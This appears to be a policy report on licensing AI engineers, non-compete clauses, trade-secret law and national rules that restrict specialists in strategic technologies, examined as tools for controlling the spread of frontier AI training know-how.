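The first two tiers reinforce each other. A data centre just below the limit for a compute licence would have roughly 100 H100 chips. Even at full speed, it would take 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to perform 10^25 operations. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, then after three years an equally capable model would need only 3.7 × 10^23 operations. The same data centre could perform those in about six weeks, and neither it nor the developer would need a licence.

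A personal licence could help close this gap. Suppose the person who directed pre-training at a leading lab joins a start-up that rents 90 chips. Under the company tiers, she and the start-up could train a model without a licence if they stayed below the thresholds. If the law also required a personal licence to direct general-purpose training of any size, she would have to apply, and the regulator would learn of the project. She could still break the law, and a cluster that small would be hard to find.

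Company licences also have critics. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of expert workshops early in this debate, thought licences to train frontier models would be difficult to implement at the time. Regulators lacked expertise, and developers might design projects to avoid the rules, much as people split bank transfers to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. They preferred to start with a registry of models. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls a licence an "anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment". Sharma partly agrees, and argues that company licences would concentrate talent in the largest firms, whereas engineers with portable personal licences could leave.

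### Fewer workers and higher pay

Personal licences can restrict competition too. About one in four American jobs requires a licence, according to Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). Economists generally find that an occupation has fewer workers and higher pay in states that license it than in states that don't. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung, for example, estimated that licensing reduces the supply of workers by 17–27%. The people who already hold licences benefit, and they often dominate the boards that decide who else can get one.

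Sharma concedes that some licensing requirements are absurd. For example, American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she thinks the general case against licensing is poorly supported, and notes that even severe critics accept licensing where customers can't judge the quality of a service. She suggests that at least half the licensing board should be people who don't practise AI engineering, and that the competition authorities should watch the board closely.

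She dismisses the evidence too quickly, because the comparisons between states are reasonable evidence about entry and pay. They are much weaker evidence about safety, which is the reason for licensing AI engineers. The harm from licensing also depends on the government's motive. Losing a fifth of its frontier researchers would hurt a country trying to stay ahead, but it would be part of the aim for a government enforcing a halt.

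Weak enforcement may be a bigger problem than high pay. Sharma reports that American medical boards are short of staff and money, and that the public often considers their discipline too slow, secretive and lenient. She proposes funding the AI board properly and giving enforcement to a separate agency. An engineer who had her licence revoked would lose her job but keep her know-how, so a secret project could easily recruit her.

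### What an examination would test

Candidates for a licence, unlike people trying to stay off a register, would have no reason to fail an examination on purpose. But it would be hard to decide what to ask them, because AI training methods can change quickly and questions about them could soon be out of date. Nuclear reactor operators are easier to examine because a reactor's controls change slowly and the plant's own staff can write the questions.

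Sharma replies that medicine and law also rely on judgement and unwritten skill, yet both set minimum standards. Her model is the main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which took thousands of experts six years to produce. That timetable would not work for AI. A short list of practices that every engineer should avoid would be easier to keep up to date.

Under a halt, a test of skill would also select the wrong people, because it would license the engineers most able to build a dangerous model. It would make more sense to vet candidates' records, as the pathogen program does, and test whether they know which research is restricted and how to report an accidental discovery. Officials could revise that test whenever the rules changed.

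### Free speech

American law makes research much harder to license than the operation of a reactor, because researchers write, publish and teach. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The government said he needed an export licence first, and he sued. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges held in *Bernstein v. United States* that source code could be protected speech. The panel found the licensing scheme unconstitutional, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not adequately challenge their decisions in court.

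The full appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The decision is therefore not binding, although another appeals court also held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Under the panel's reasoning, a licence with precise criteria, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge would be easier to defend than the one Bernstein faced.

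The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it harder to control what licensed professionals say. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. A counsellor who used only conversation sued, and the court ruled for her 8–1 on 31 March. It held that the law, as applied to her, discriminated by viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have used a more demanding test. Under the strictest such test, strict scrutiny, a state must prove that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

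Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment. The court answered that speech does not become conduct because a government renames it, and that licensed professionals have much the same free-speech rights as anyone else. It also observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, not a professional's point of view. Under that reasoning, a law could still require an engineer to pass a test or a records check before running a large cluster.

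Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Chemerinsky (2026), in *Conversion therapy and professional speech*, warns that it could endanger countless rules for professionals. *SCOTUS to Colorado*, by the technology trade group NetChoice, says the court only clarified existing law. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that any professional standard is now at risk if someone can plausibly describe it as a limit on speech. Many standards for AI engineers would fit that description, since much of the engineers' work is writing code and explaining methods.

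Sharma suggests that the profession might one day prohibit the release of highly capable open models, which would let engineers refuse an order to publish one. After *Chiles*, an engineer who lost her licence for publishing such a model would have a stronger case against the licensing board, though it is unsettled whether model weights count as speech. The board could more easily defend punishing her for a faulty product, because the court distinguished Colorado's law from malpractice claims, which require proof that a professional's breach of duty caused an injury.

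The government could reply that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, and a court might well agree. The government would still have to show that the licence restricted no more speech than necessary. That would be difficult if the licence covered publishing or teaching training methods, particularly if controls on large computing clusters could prevent most of the danger.

A licence to direct large training runs has the best chance of surviving because it governs the use of machines. ControlAI's training licence could include this requirement by making each developer name a few licensed people who would be personally responsible for the run. Only a few hundred people would need a licence. Researchers testing new methods on eight chips would not need one, even though their results might later allow someone else to train a dangerous model below the threshold.

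## Non-compete clauses and other limits in employment contracts

AI companies already use employment contracts, rather than licences or official lists, to limit where some of their researchers can work next. The best-known term is the non-compete clause. Whether it can be enforced depends heavily on where the employee works, and most of the American frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where courts do not enforce it.

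### California

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from a lawful profession, trade or business. The rule dates from 1872. It has a few exceptions, mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to add another for clauses that restrain an employee only slightly.

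Many employers kept putting non-competes in their contracts anyway, and employees who didn't know the law complied. Two additions to the code took effect in January 2024. Section 16600.5 makes a non-compete void wherever and whenever the parties signed it, and lets the employee sue a company that tries to enforce it. Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful to put a non-compete in an employment contract. It also gave employers until 14 February 2024 to tell affected staff in writing that their old clauses were void.

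Courts in other states don't have to follow California's ban on non-competes. In 2024 an executive left DraftKings, a betting company based in Boston, and moved to California to work for a rival. A federal court in Massachusetts held him to his one-year non-compete, even for work in California, and an appeals court upheld the order that September. An AI researcher who has always worked in San Francisco can join a competitor immediately, but one who moves there from Boston could be held to a non-compete as the executive was.

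### The failed national ban

In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to extend something like California's rule to the whole country by issuing a ban on most non-competes. *Noncompetes and the spread of ideas* (Smith, 2026) summarises the FTC's argument that freer movement would raise workers' pay and help people start businesses. A federal court in Texas set the ban aside in August 2024, before it took effect, holding that Congress had not given the FTC the power to make it. In September 2025 the FTC dropped its appeal and opened a public inquiry into non-competes instead.

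Non-compete clauses therefore remain mostly a matter of state law. Employees leave for competitors even in states that enforce the clauses. Littler's *How Employers are Enforcing Non-Compete and Confidentiality Agreements* (2026) reports that 92% of employers in a survey of more than 300 American executives had lost staff to competitors in the previous twelve months. The figure covers employers of every kind and includes those that lost only one person.

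### Britain and Google DeepMind

British courts enforce a non-compete only if the employer can show that it is reasonable, meaning that it protects something legitimate, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than necessary. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), about 5 million employees in Great Britain have such a clause, typically lasting around six months. Courts would accept more than twelve months only in exceptional circumstances. But the losing side generally pays the winner's legal costs, so an employee may obey a doubtful clause rather than test it in court.

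Fortune (2025) described reports that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was slowing departures by holding some AI researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months. The researchers reportedly stayed on full pay during that time, so the effect was much like garden leave.

Some British start-ups want non-compete clauses abolished. Koopman (2026), in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*, reports on an open letter that 22 founders and executives, several of them from AI companies, signed in September. The signatories called labour mobility a "classic collective action problem", because no company wants to release its staff while its competitors hold on to theirs.

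On 9 October, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-compete clauses. *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026) notes that the announcement gave no detail of how the law would work. The Budget that followed added little clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. The existing rules therefore still apply.

The options in the working paper would affect AI labs differently. A complete ban would free researchers in London from non-competes, as in San Francisco. A ban below a salary threshold would not help most frontier researchers, because they earn too much. The government also suggested a limit of three months for companies with more than 250 staff and six months for smaller ones, so a small start-up could keep a departing researcher from joining a competitor for twice as long as Google could.

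Employers would also look for other ways to keep people. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects them to turn to garden leave, although Burnham said he would tackle long notice periods too. For anyone keeping a register, garden leave is better than a non-compete because the researcher is still an employee, so the company knows where she is and the authorities get several months' warning of her move.

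### China

Chinese law gives employers more power than British law does, but requires them to compensate the employees they restrict. Under the Labour Contract Law, a company can impose a non-compete of up to two years on senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, and must pay them monthly throughout.

The statute leaves the amount of compensation to the contract. If the contract doesn't specify one, a worker who has kept to the restriction can claim 30% of average pay over the previous year, under a 2021 Supreme People's Court interpretation. Guidelines issued by the labour ministry in September 2025 recommend at least 50% for restrictions longer than a year. If the company stops paying for three months, the worker can ask a court to end the restriction. The company can also release the worker early, but may have to pay up to three more months' compensation.

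The table compares these rules with those of Massachusetts, which represents the American states that enforce non-competes within limits.

| Place | Enforceable against a researcher? | Longest usual period | Pay during the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | None | None |
| Massachusetts | Yes, within statutory limits | 12 months | Half of salary, or something else the parties agree |
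| Britain | If reasonable | 12 months | Not required, though DeepMind reportedly pays |
| China | Yes, for senior or confidential roles | 24 months | Required |

France, Germany and Italy also require compensation, which matters for labs such as Mistral in Paris.

### What the clauses do to mobility

Some of the best evidence on non-competes comes from Michigan. In 1985 its legislature replaced the state's antitrust laws, and in doing so repealed a 1905 act that had banned non-competes. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found no sign that lawmakers had meant to change the rule (*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, 2009). Employers therefore gained the power to enforce non-competes for reasons unrelated to how often inventors were changing jobs.

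The researchers followed inventors through patents. A patent names its inventor and usually the company that owns it, so two successive patents with different owners suggest a change of job. They then compared Michigan with states that refused to enforce non-competes both before and after 1985:

Effect = (change in mobility in Michigan) − (change in mobility in the other states)

Subtracting the change in the other states removes national trends, such as a recession that discouraged people from changing jobs. The researchers also allowed for upheaval in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states, and by more for inventors with employer-specific skills and those in narrow technical fields.

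An 8 per cent fall in job moves is small for a security measure. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people on a register would otherwise change employer in a year, a fall of that size would prevent about 80 moves. The effect on people who had signed a non-compete was probably larger, because the average includes inventors who hadn't. Patent data also omit anyone who changed jobs and never patented again. Still, frontier researchers have narrow and valuable skills, so the stronger result for specialists is more relevant.

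*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) studied job changes in California using 1994 to 2001 data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey that asks people whether they still work for the same employer. Among college-educated men in the computer industry, living in Silicon Valley raised the chance of changing employer in a given month by about 0.8 percentage points, which made their mobility roughly 40% higher than the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed employers about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that state law plays some part.

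However, Californians outside the computer industry changed jobs no more often than people in other states, although section 16600 protects them too. The law seems to permit job-hopping but not to cause it on its own. Fallick and colleagues think computer companies benefit unusually from job-hopping, because talent can move quickly to whichever company has the best design. The study compares places rather than measuring a change over time, so it can't rule out that some other feature of California's computer industry explains the job-hopping there.

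A recent experiment avoids that problem by assigning contracts at random. *Removing noncompetes increased recruiters' mobility and earnings* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes about 14,000 offers that two finance firms made to freelance recruiters. Every contract had a confidentiality clause, but only some had a non-compete. Recruiters without a non-compete were 36–52% more likely to move between the two firms and earned 12–17% more from them in total. These were short freelance jobs, very different from a research post at Google, but the result shows that a non-compete can reduce mobility even among people already bound by a confidentiality clause.

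Some of this effect comes from what people believe about the law. Starr (2026), in *The Economics of Noncompete Clauses*, reviews evidence that the clauses change behaviour even where no court would enforce them, and that they affect workers who never signed one. Starr finds that less restrictive terms often seem to protect the employer adequately. That helps a company worried about its customer list, but it is less reassuring for a government trying to contain know-how about training AI models, because a confidentiality clause lets the researcher leave and relies on her not to disclose what she knows.

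### Two departures from Google

In June 2026 Google lost two of its best-known researchers within days. Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models and had helped invent the transformer, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, reports that Google's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday.

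Shazeer left Google in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.ai, and returned in 2024 in a deal that reportedly cost Google $2.7 billion. Less than two years later he left again. If a deal that large didn't keep him, ordinary retention pay seems unlikely to stop researchers from leaving.

Both men could be useful without taking any files with them. According to Axios, the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to recruit other scientists. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper to Anthropic. A contract can include a promise not to recruit former colleagues, but California courts have become reluctant to enforce those promises too.

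The two moves were part of a larger movement of staff out of DeepMind. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two.

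Three direct rivals hired 60% of the people who left the frontier lab best known for using non-competes. The figures don't separate London from California, and nobody knows how many more would have gone without the clauses. But a non-compete of six or twelve months only delays a move, and a determined researcher can wait until it ends, especially on full pay.

### Trade-secret suits

A company that can't stop an employee from leaving can still sue her if she takes trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Training code, data recipes and unpublished results can qualify. According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers say these suits are increasing because companies are competing for engineers and other legal protection for AI is weak.

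In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, accusing him of copying confidential files before he left. Within days, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered him to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection and temporarily barred him from any work on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor. The ban was stricter than most non-competes, which California doesn't allow. The judge could impose it because xAI alleged that Li had taken particular files.

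In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. The same judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. In her view, xAI had described what its former employees did but had not shown misconduct by OpenAI. Hiring several people from a competitor is legal, and courts look for evidence that the new employer sought or used the secrets.

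Companies outside California have similar worries. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Open AI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026), an employment lawyer warned that hiring a rival's staff still carries some risk in Ontario, despite the province's ban on non-competes.

Theft of trade secrets can also be a crime. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer accused of copying files about AI chips, was one of the few to face a trial, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Criminal law is closer to what a security regime needs, because an employer can't drop a prosecution. But it covers the same kind of information as a civil claim, and prosecutors could show the jury the files Ding had copied. They would not have that kind of evidence against an engineer who remembers that a certain mixture of data ruined a training run.

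The law also lets employees keep their general skill and experience, because otherwise nobody could change jobs. Knowing how to train models involves both trade secrets and general skill. A list of 200 failed experiments may be a trade secret, but the instinct an engineer developed from watching them fail is probably hers to use. Trade secret suits therefore give the least protection to tacit knowledge, which is the hardest part for a rival to get without hiring her.

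### Inevitable disclosure

Some American courts have tried to close this gap with the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. It lets a court block an employee from taking a new job, without proof of theft, because she could not do the work without using her old employer's secrets. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew its plans for sports drinks, accepted a job at Quaker, which made Gatorade. An appeals court upheld an order keeping him out of the job for about five months.

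The inevitable disclosure doctrine fits frontier researchers very well, because someone who has learned that a training method fails can't forget it when they change jobs. But California's courts rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would impose a non-compete on an employee who had never agreed to one. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge may not prevent someone from taking a job outright, and any conditions must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows".

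That phrase rules out almost exactly what a register would record. Even if an official proved that an engineer had directed a frontier training run, that would not be enough under this act to keep her out of a similar job.

### Pay and silence

Companies also try to make leaving expensive. A researcher may receive shares in instalments over four years and lose the remainder on resigning. If she would lose $10 million, a rival can offer to replace it and add more. Stock in a company about to go public is particularly attractive, and Nolan's interviewees gave it as one reason for leaving DeepMind. A secret government-backed project might struggle to offer shares, but it could outbid any of these companies.

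The Department for Business and Trade expects some British employers to respond to a ban on non-compete clauses by cancelling deferred pay for staff who join a competitor. Employers might also share less information inside the company, which would reduce what each leaver knows. DeepMind has already tightened its control of publications, with a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Zeki's founder thinks this may have driven away researchers who wanted to publish. If so, the tighter control helped move know-how to competitors, although it was meant to keep it in the company.

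Other clauses restrict what former staff may say. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that DeepMind staff are challenging a clause that forbids them from ever disparaging the company. Google says it will ease the terms for new hires. British law voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a legally protected disclosure of wrongdoing. But an engineer may not know whether a concern about an AI system qualifies, and inspectors looking for a secret project depend on such people coming forward.

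### Agreements not to hire each other's staff

The labs could, in theory, agree not to hire one another's researchers. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of a similar arrangement, in which they agreed not to approach each other's employees, and the companies settled. About 64,000 workers brought a private case, and Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to end it in 2015. The companies had quietly gained some of the control over staff that section 16600 prevented them from getting through non-compete clauses.

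Under American antitrust law, companies working on a joint project may be able to agree not to recruit each other's staff while it lasts, provided this is reasonably necessary to the project. A no-poaching agreement with no such purpose is illegal in itself, and since 2016 the Justice Department has said it may prosecute such agreements as crimes. It has struggled to win convictions, and in 2022, for example, a Colorado jury acquitted the healthcare company DaVita. European regulators have become stricter too, and in June 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for conduct that included a no-poaching agreement.

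If frontier labs agreed during a voluntary pause to stop hiring each other's training staff, safety would probably not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

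The government can protect a pact among existing labs from antitrust claims. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against such claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence, and Congress could pass a wider exemption. But the pact would not bind a new start-up, a foreign company or a university, and a researcher could leave for any of them.

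### Why a private promise makes a poor security measure

A non-compete protects one employer from competition. Suppose Anna Weber, the engineer whose frontier project closes under the draft treaty, had worked in London and signed a twelve-month clause. Her old employer could waive it in exchange for a payment from her new one, or decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the bad publicity. Nobody else could enforce it, because nobody else was a party to the contract. If her new employer were a secret project run by her own government, her old employer might not dare to sue.

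Non-compete clauses would also be weakest during a halt, when thousands of people who know how to train AI models would be looking for work. A British employer has to show that the clause protects a legitimate business interest, which is hard to do for a business the law has just closed. Massachusetts doesn't enforce non-competes against people who have been laid off, which would include many researchers in a halt. In China, a bankrupt lab would stop paying compensation, and its former staff could ask a court to release them from the clause after three months without payment.

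The other problem is how long non-competes last. Other developers take between six weeks and ten months to match a leading model, so a one-year non-compete can cover most of the period in which a company's secret is worth protecting. But it would achieve very little under a halt meant to last twenty years.

These clauses are more useful to a government protecting a national lead, since it mostly needs to delay the spread of its companies' newest methods. But the company would decide which moves to oppose. Google has as much reason to stop a researcher from joining Anthropic as from joining a Chinese lab, although only the second move would weaken the American lead.

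### What a legislature would have to enact

A public restriction would have to create a duty that the researcher owes to the state. No employer could waive it, and it would continue after the employer closed. Some countries already impose statutory duties on specialists in strategic technologies, but American lawmakers would need to decide several points from scratch in a law for private AI researchers.

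Congress would first have to define whom the law covers and what it forbids them to do. The simplest test for coverage is past work on large training runs. The law should forbid only a narrow activity, such as directing or substantially assisting the training of a general-purpose model without permission. A ban on working for any "AI company" would keep Weber from her job on medical scans, work the draft treaty encourages.

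The law should also bind employers. A company with chips and bank accounts is easier to punish than an engineer, and it could check the register before hiring someone. If Congress wanted the labs to coordinate their hiring, it would need to add an antitrust exemption. It would not have to repeal section 16600, because that section only voids contracts and has no effect on a federal statute.

China's rule suggests that whoever restricts a person's work should compensate them. If 10,000 people had been earning an average of $500,000 a year and the government paid each of them half their salary, it would spend $2.5 billion a year. Most of them could earn a good living in permitted AI work, so a fairer scheme might pay only the difference between their old and new salaries. Unlike a ban alone, compensation would also give people a reason to stay in touch with the agency.

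Finally, a lasting duty needs an expiry date that can be renewed, as entries on the register do. Without one, a data specialist who spent eighteen months at a lab in her twenties could still be restricted at sixty.

### Constitutional objections

Researchers would probably argue first that the law deprives them of their liberty to work. This argument is weak in the United States when the rule is general. Since the 1930s, courts have upheld economic regulation if the legislature had any rational reason for it, and in *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) the Supreme Court accepted an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. Preventing a dangerous AI system is a much better reason than Oklahoma had for that law.

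Applying the rule to a particular person is harder, because the government must normally give notice and a fair hearing before it takes away someone's livelihood. William Greene, an engineer and executive at a defence contractor, lost his security clearance and then his job in 1953 because of statements by informants he never met. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised such a procedure. The court avoided deciding whether the procedure would be constitutional if clearly authorised. A register that relied on foreign intelligence would raise that question again.

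Congress also couldn't decide for itself who goes on the register. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish named people or an easily identified group without a trial. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Supreme Court used this rule to strike down a law that made it a crime for a member of the Communist Party to hold union office. A statute that listed 150 engineers by name would be at serious risk of being struck down too. A statute would be much safer if it set a general test, left an agency to apply it and aimed to prevent future harm.

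The First Amendment would protect researchers who want to publish or teach, for much the same reasons that it limits licensing. A ban on directing large training runs is easier to defend than a ban on advising a friend about how to direct one, but much tacit knowledge spreads through advice. The draft treaty would have governments prevent both the work and the advice.

A law that forced researchers to stay in their jobs would face a different obstacle, the Thirteenth Amendment, which prohibits involuntary servitude. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court relied on that amendment to strike down a state law that in effect made it a crime to quit a job after taking an advance on wages. Congress can probably bar an engineer from training frontier models anywhere, but it almost certainly can't order her to keep training them for Google, even if that might help the country keep its lead.

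Consent would remove some of these difficulties. The CIA has its officers sign a lifelong agreement to submit their writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced one against a former officer who had published a book without permission, and the government took his profits even though it didn't claim the book contained secrets. Congress could require anyone who wants access to a frontier model's weights or training code to sign an agreement with the government about later work. The courts would have to decide whether the reasoning in *Snepp* extends from government staff to private employees, and from publishing a book to taking a job. Such agreements would also miss people who had already left the labs and no longer wanted access, since they would have no reason to sign.

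## Laws that restrict specialists in strategic technologies

Several democracies already have laws that restrict people because of what they know, mostly in chipmaking, weapons and intelligence. These laws show what duties a democracy will impose on specialists and how far it enforces those duties, although legislators did not have AI training in mind.

| Law | Who is covered | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
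| South Korea: strategic industries | Specialists designated at their company's request | Keep to any contract that limits moves to foreign competitors | Contract claims for a move; at least five years in prison for leaking technology for use abroad |
| Taiwan: travel to China | People on government-funded core technology projects, and for three years afterwards | Get approval before visiting China | Fine of NT$2–10 million (roughly $60,000–$300,000) |
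| United States: deemed exports | Anyone sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country | Get a licence first | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| United States: "US persons" rule | Citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the country | Get a licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China | The same |
| United States: former intelligence staff | People who held especially sensitive posts | No security work for foreign governments for 30 months | Up to five years in prison |

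### South Korea's designated specialists

South Korea's *Act on Special Measures* (2022) covers technologies that the industry minister has declared strategic, such as advanced chips and batteries. It took effect on 4 August 2022, according to Chambers' *Korea implements new Act on Special Measures*. A company that holds such a technology can ask the minister to designate particular jobs and people as specialised. The minister decides after consulting a committee of up to 20 members, chaired by the prime minister. The Act's article on designation doesn't require the employee's consent.

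Designation lets the company sign a contract with the specialist that bars her from moving to the same type of business overseas for a set period, but it forbids nothing by itself. The contract can also require her to say where she works after she retires. In return, the government must prepare measures to encourage specialists to stay in South Korea and develop their careers there, and it can pay part of the cost.

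The company can also ask for her travel records. The industry minister gets them from the justice minister and passes them on if the engineer consents or if there is serious concern that the technology will leak abroad. An employer could therefore learn that an engineer had made four trips to Shanghai in a year, which few private employers in other countries could find out.

The restriction on changing jobs applies only if the company chooses to include it in the specialist's contract. The statute itself prohibits only stealing the technology, disclosing it, exporting it without approval or keeping copies. A specialist who joined a Chinese competitor and disclosed nothing would at most have broken her contract.

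The best-known Korean prosecutions have also concerned leaks. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. That December, prosecutors charged ten more people over leaks to CXMT and said one had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. The conduct in these cases began years before the 2022 act. Figures on how many specialists the minister has designated are hard to find, so it is unclear whether designation or the travel records have stopped anyone.

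### Taiwan's approval for visits to China

Taiwan amended its law on relations with China in 2022 to cover people who work on "national core key technologies". They need a review committee's approval before they visit China if the government commissioned, subsidised or invested in their work above a set level. This requirement lasts for three years after they leave the job. In December 2023 the government published a first list of 22 technologies, including chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below.

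The funding test makes the group easy to identify, because a ministry knows which projects it has funded. But it leaves out an engineer whose company funds all its own research, even if she knows more than anyone on a publicly funded project. The rule is also narrower than an exit rule such as China's because it covers only one destination, so a Taiwanese specialist could meet a Chinese recruiter in Singapore without approval.

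Fines for unapproved trips have attracted little public notice. Taiwan's most prominent case involving a core technology concerned trade secrets. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three former employees of the chipmaker TSMC over information about its most advanced process. They allegedly took it to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier, so a rule about visiting China would not have stopped them.

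### Deemed exports

American export law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence, even if this happens inside the United States. A conversation or a look at a drawing can count as a release. Permanent residents of the United States and people with asylum or refugee status are exempt. An employer that wants a Chinese engineer on a work visa to join a controlled project must therefore apply for a licence before showing her the material.

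The duty falls on whoever shares the technology. John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year prison sentence in 2009, partly for letting Chinese and Iranian students work with technical data from an Air Force drone project. Prosecutors charged him under a separate law on arms exports, which applies the same principle.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department demanded that Anthropic get a licence before foreign nationals used two of its models, a requirement much like a deemed-export rule. Anthropic responded by suspending the models for everyone, which suggests how disruptive such a rule can be for a company with international staff and customers.

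AI training methods mostly fall outside the American export control list, which describes chips and chipmaking tools in detail. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the rule did not cover the skills of the people who made them. In May, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

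### Former intelligence staff

In 2021 three former American intelligence and military operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution for hacking on behalf of a company in the United Arab Emirates. Prosecutors had relied on laws about hacking and arms exports, because no law directly barred former intelligence staff from such jobs until Congress passed one in March 2022.

A US law covers people who held posts with access to especially sensitive intelligence sources or methods. For 30 months after leaving, they may not do intelligence, military or internal security work for a foreign government or a company it controls. A later amendment made the ban permanent for several governments, including China's and Russia's. Staff must sign an agreement to report such jobs to their former agency, and the director of national intelligence can grant waivers. Any prosecutions under the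 law have drawn little attention.

This is the closest American precedent for a register with a work restriction attached. It applies to named people after they resign, limits a defined kind of work, requires regular reports and has criminal penalties. Thirty months is far longer than other developers currently need to match a leading AI model. But the people it covers worked for the government and knew about the duty before they saw any secrets. Congress would find it harder to impose it on engineers who joined a private company on ordinary terms.

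### The October 2022 rule on "US persons"

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced broad limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It also barred any "US person" from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, even if no American product was involved. The agency's reasons were military. Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which revised the rule, argued that AI built on advanced chips would make military decisions faster and more accurate.

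According to K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022), "US person" covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, certain people with asylum status, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States, whatever their nationality.

The rule defined advanced chipmaking by what a factory could produce. *Prohibited US Person Activities* (Georgi, Hassoun and colleagues, 2022) lists the thresholds. Logic chips, which do the calculations in a computer, counted as advanced if they had a non-planar design or were made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or less. Flash memory counted if it had 128 layers or more. Working memory counted if its half-pitch, a measure of how closely the circuits are packed, was 18 nanometres or less.

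The restrictions on people took effect on 12 October, and that day the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop dealing with Chinese customers. Its memo, quoted in eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel*, also covered green card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States. The Chinese toolmaker Naura told employees with American nationality to stop research immediately, according to *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022).

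Within about a week of the announcement, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began pulling staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022) says the toolmakers withdrew from nearly all the Chinese chip factories they had been supporting, including those of CXMT and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. It also describes chaotic meetings in which toolmakers, customers and officials tried to work out what the rule required. Chip factories run day and night and their machines need constant maintenance, so losing support engineers could quickly reduce output.

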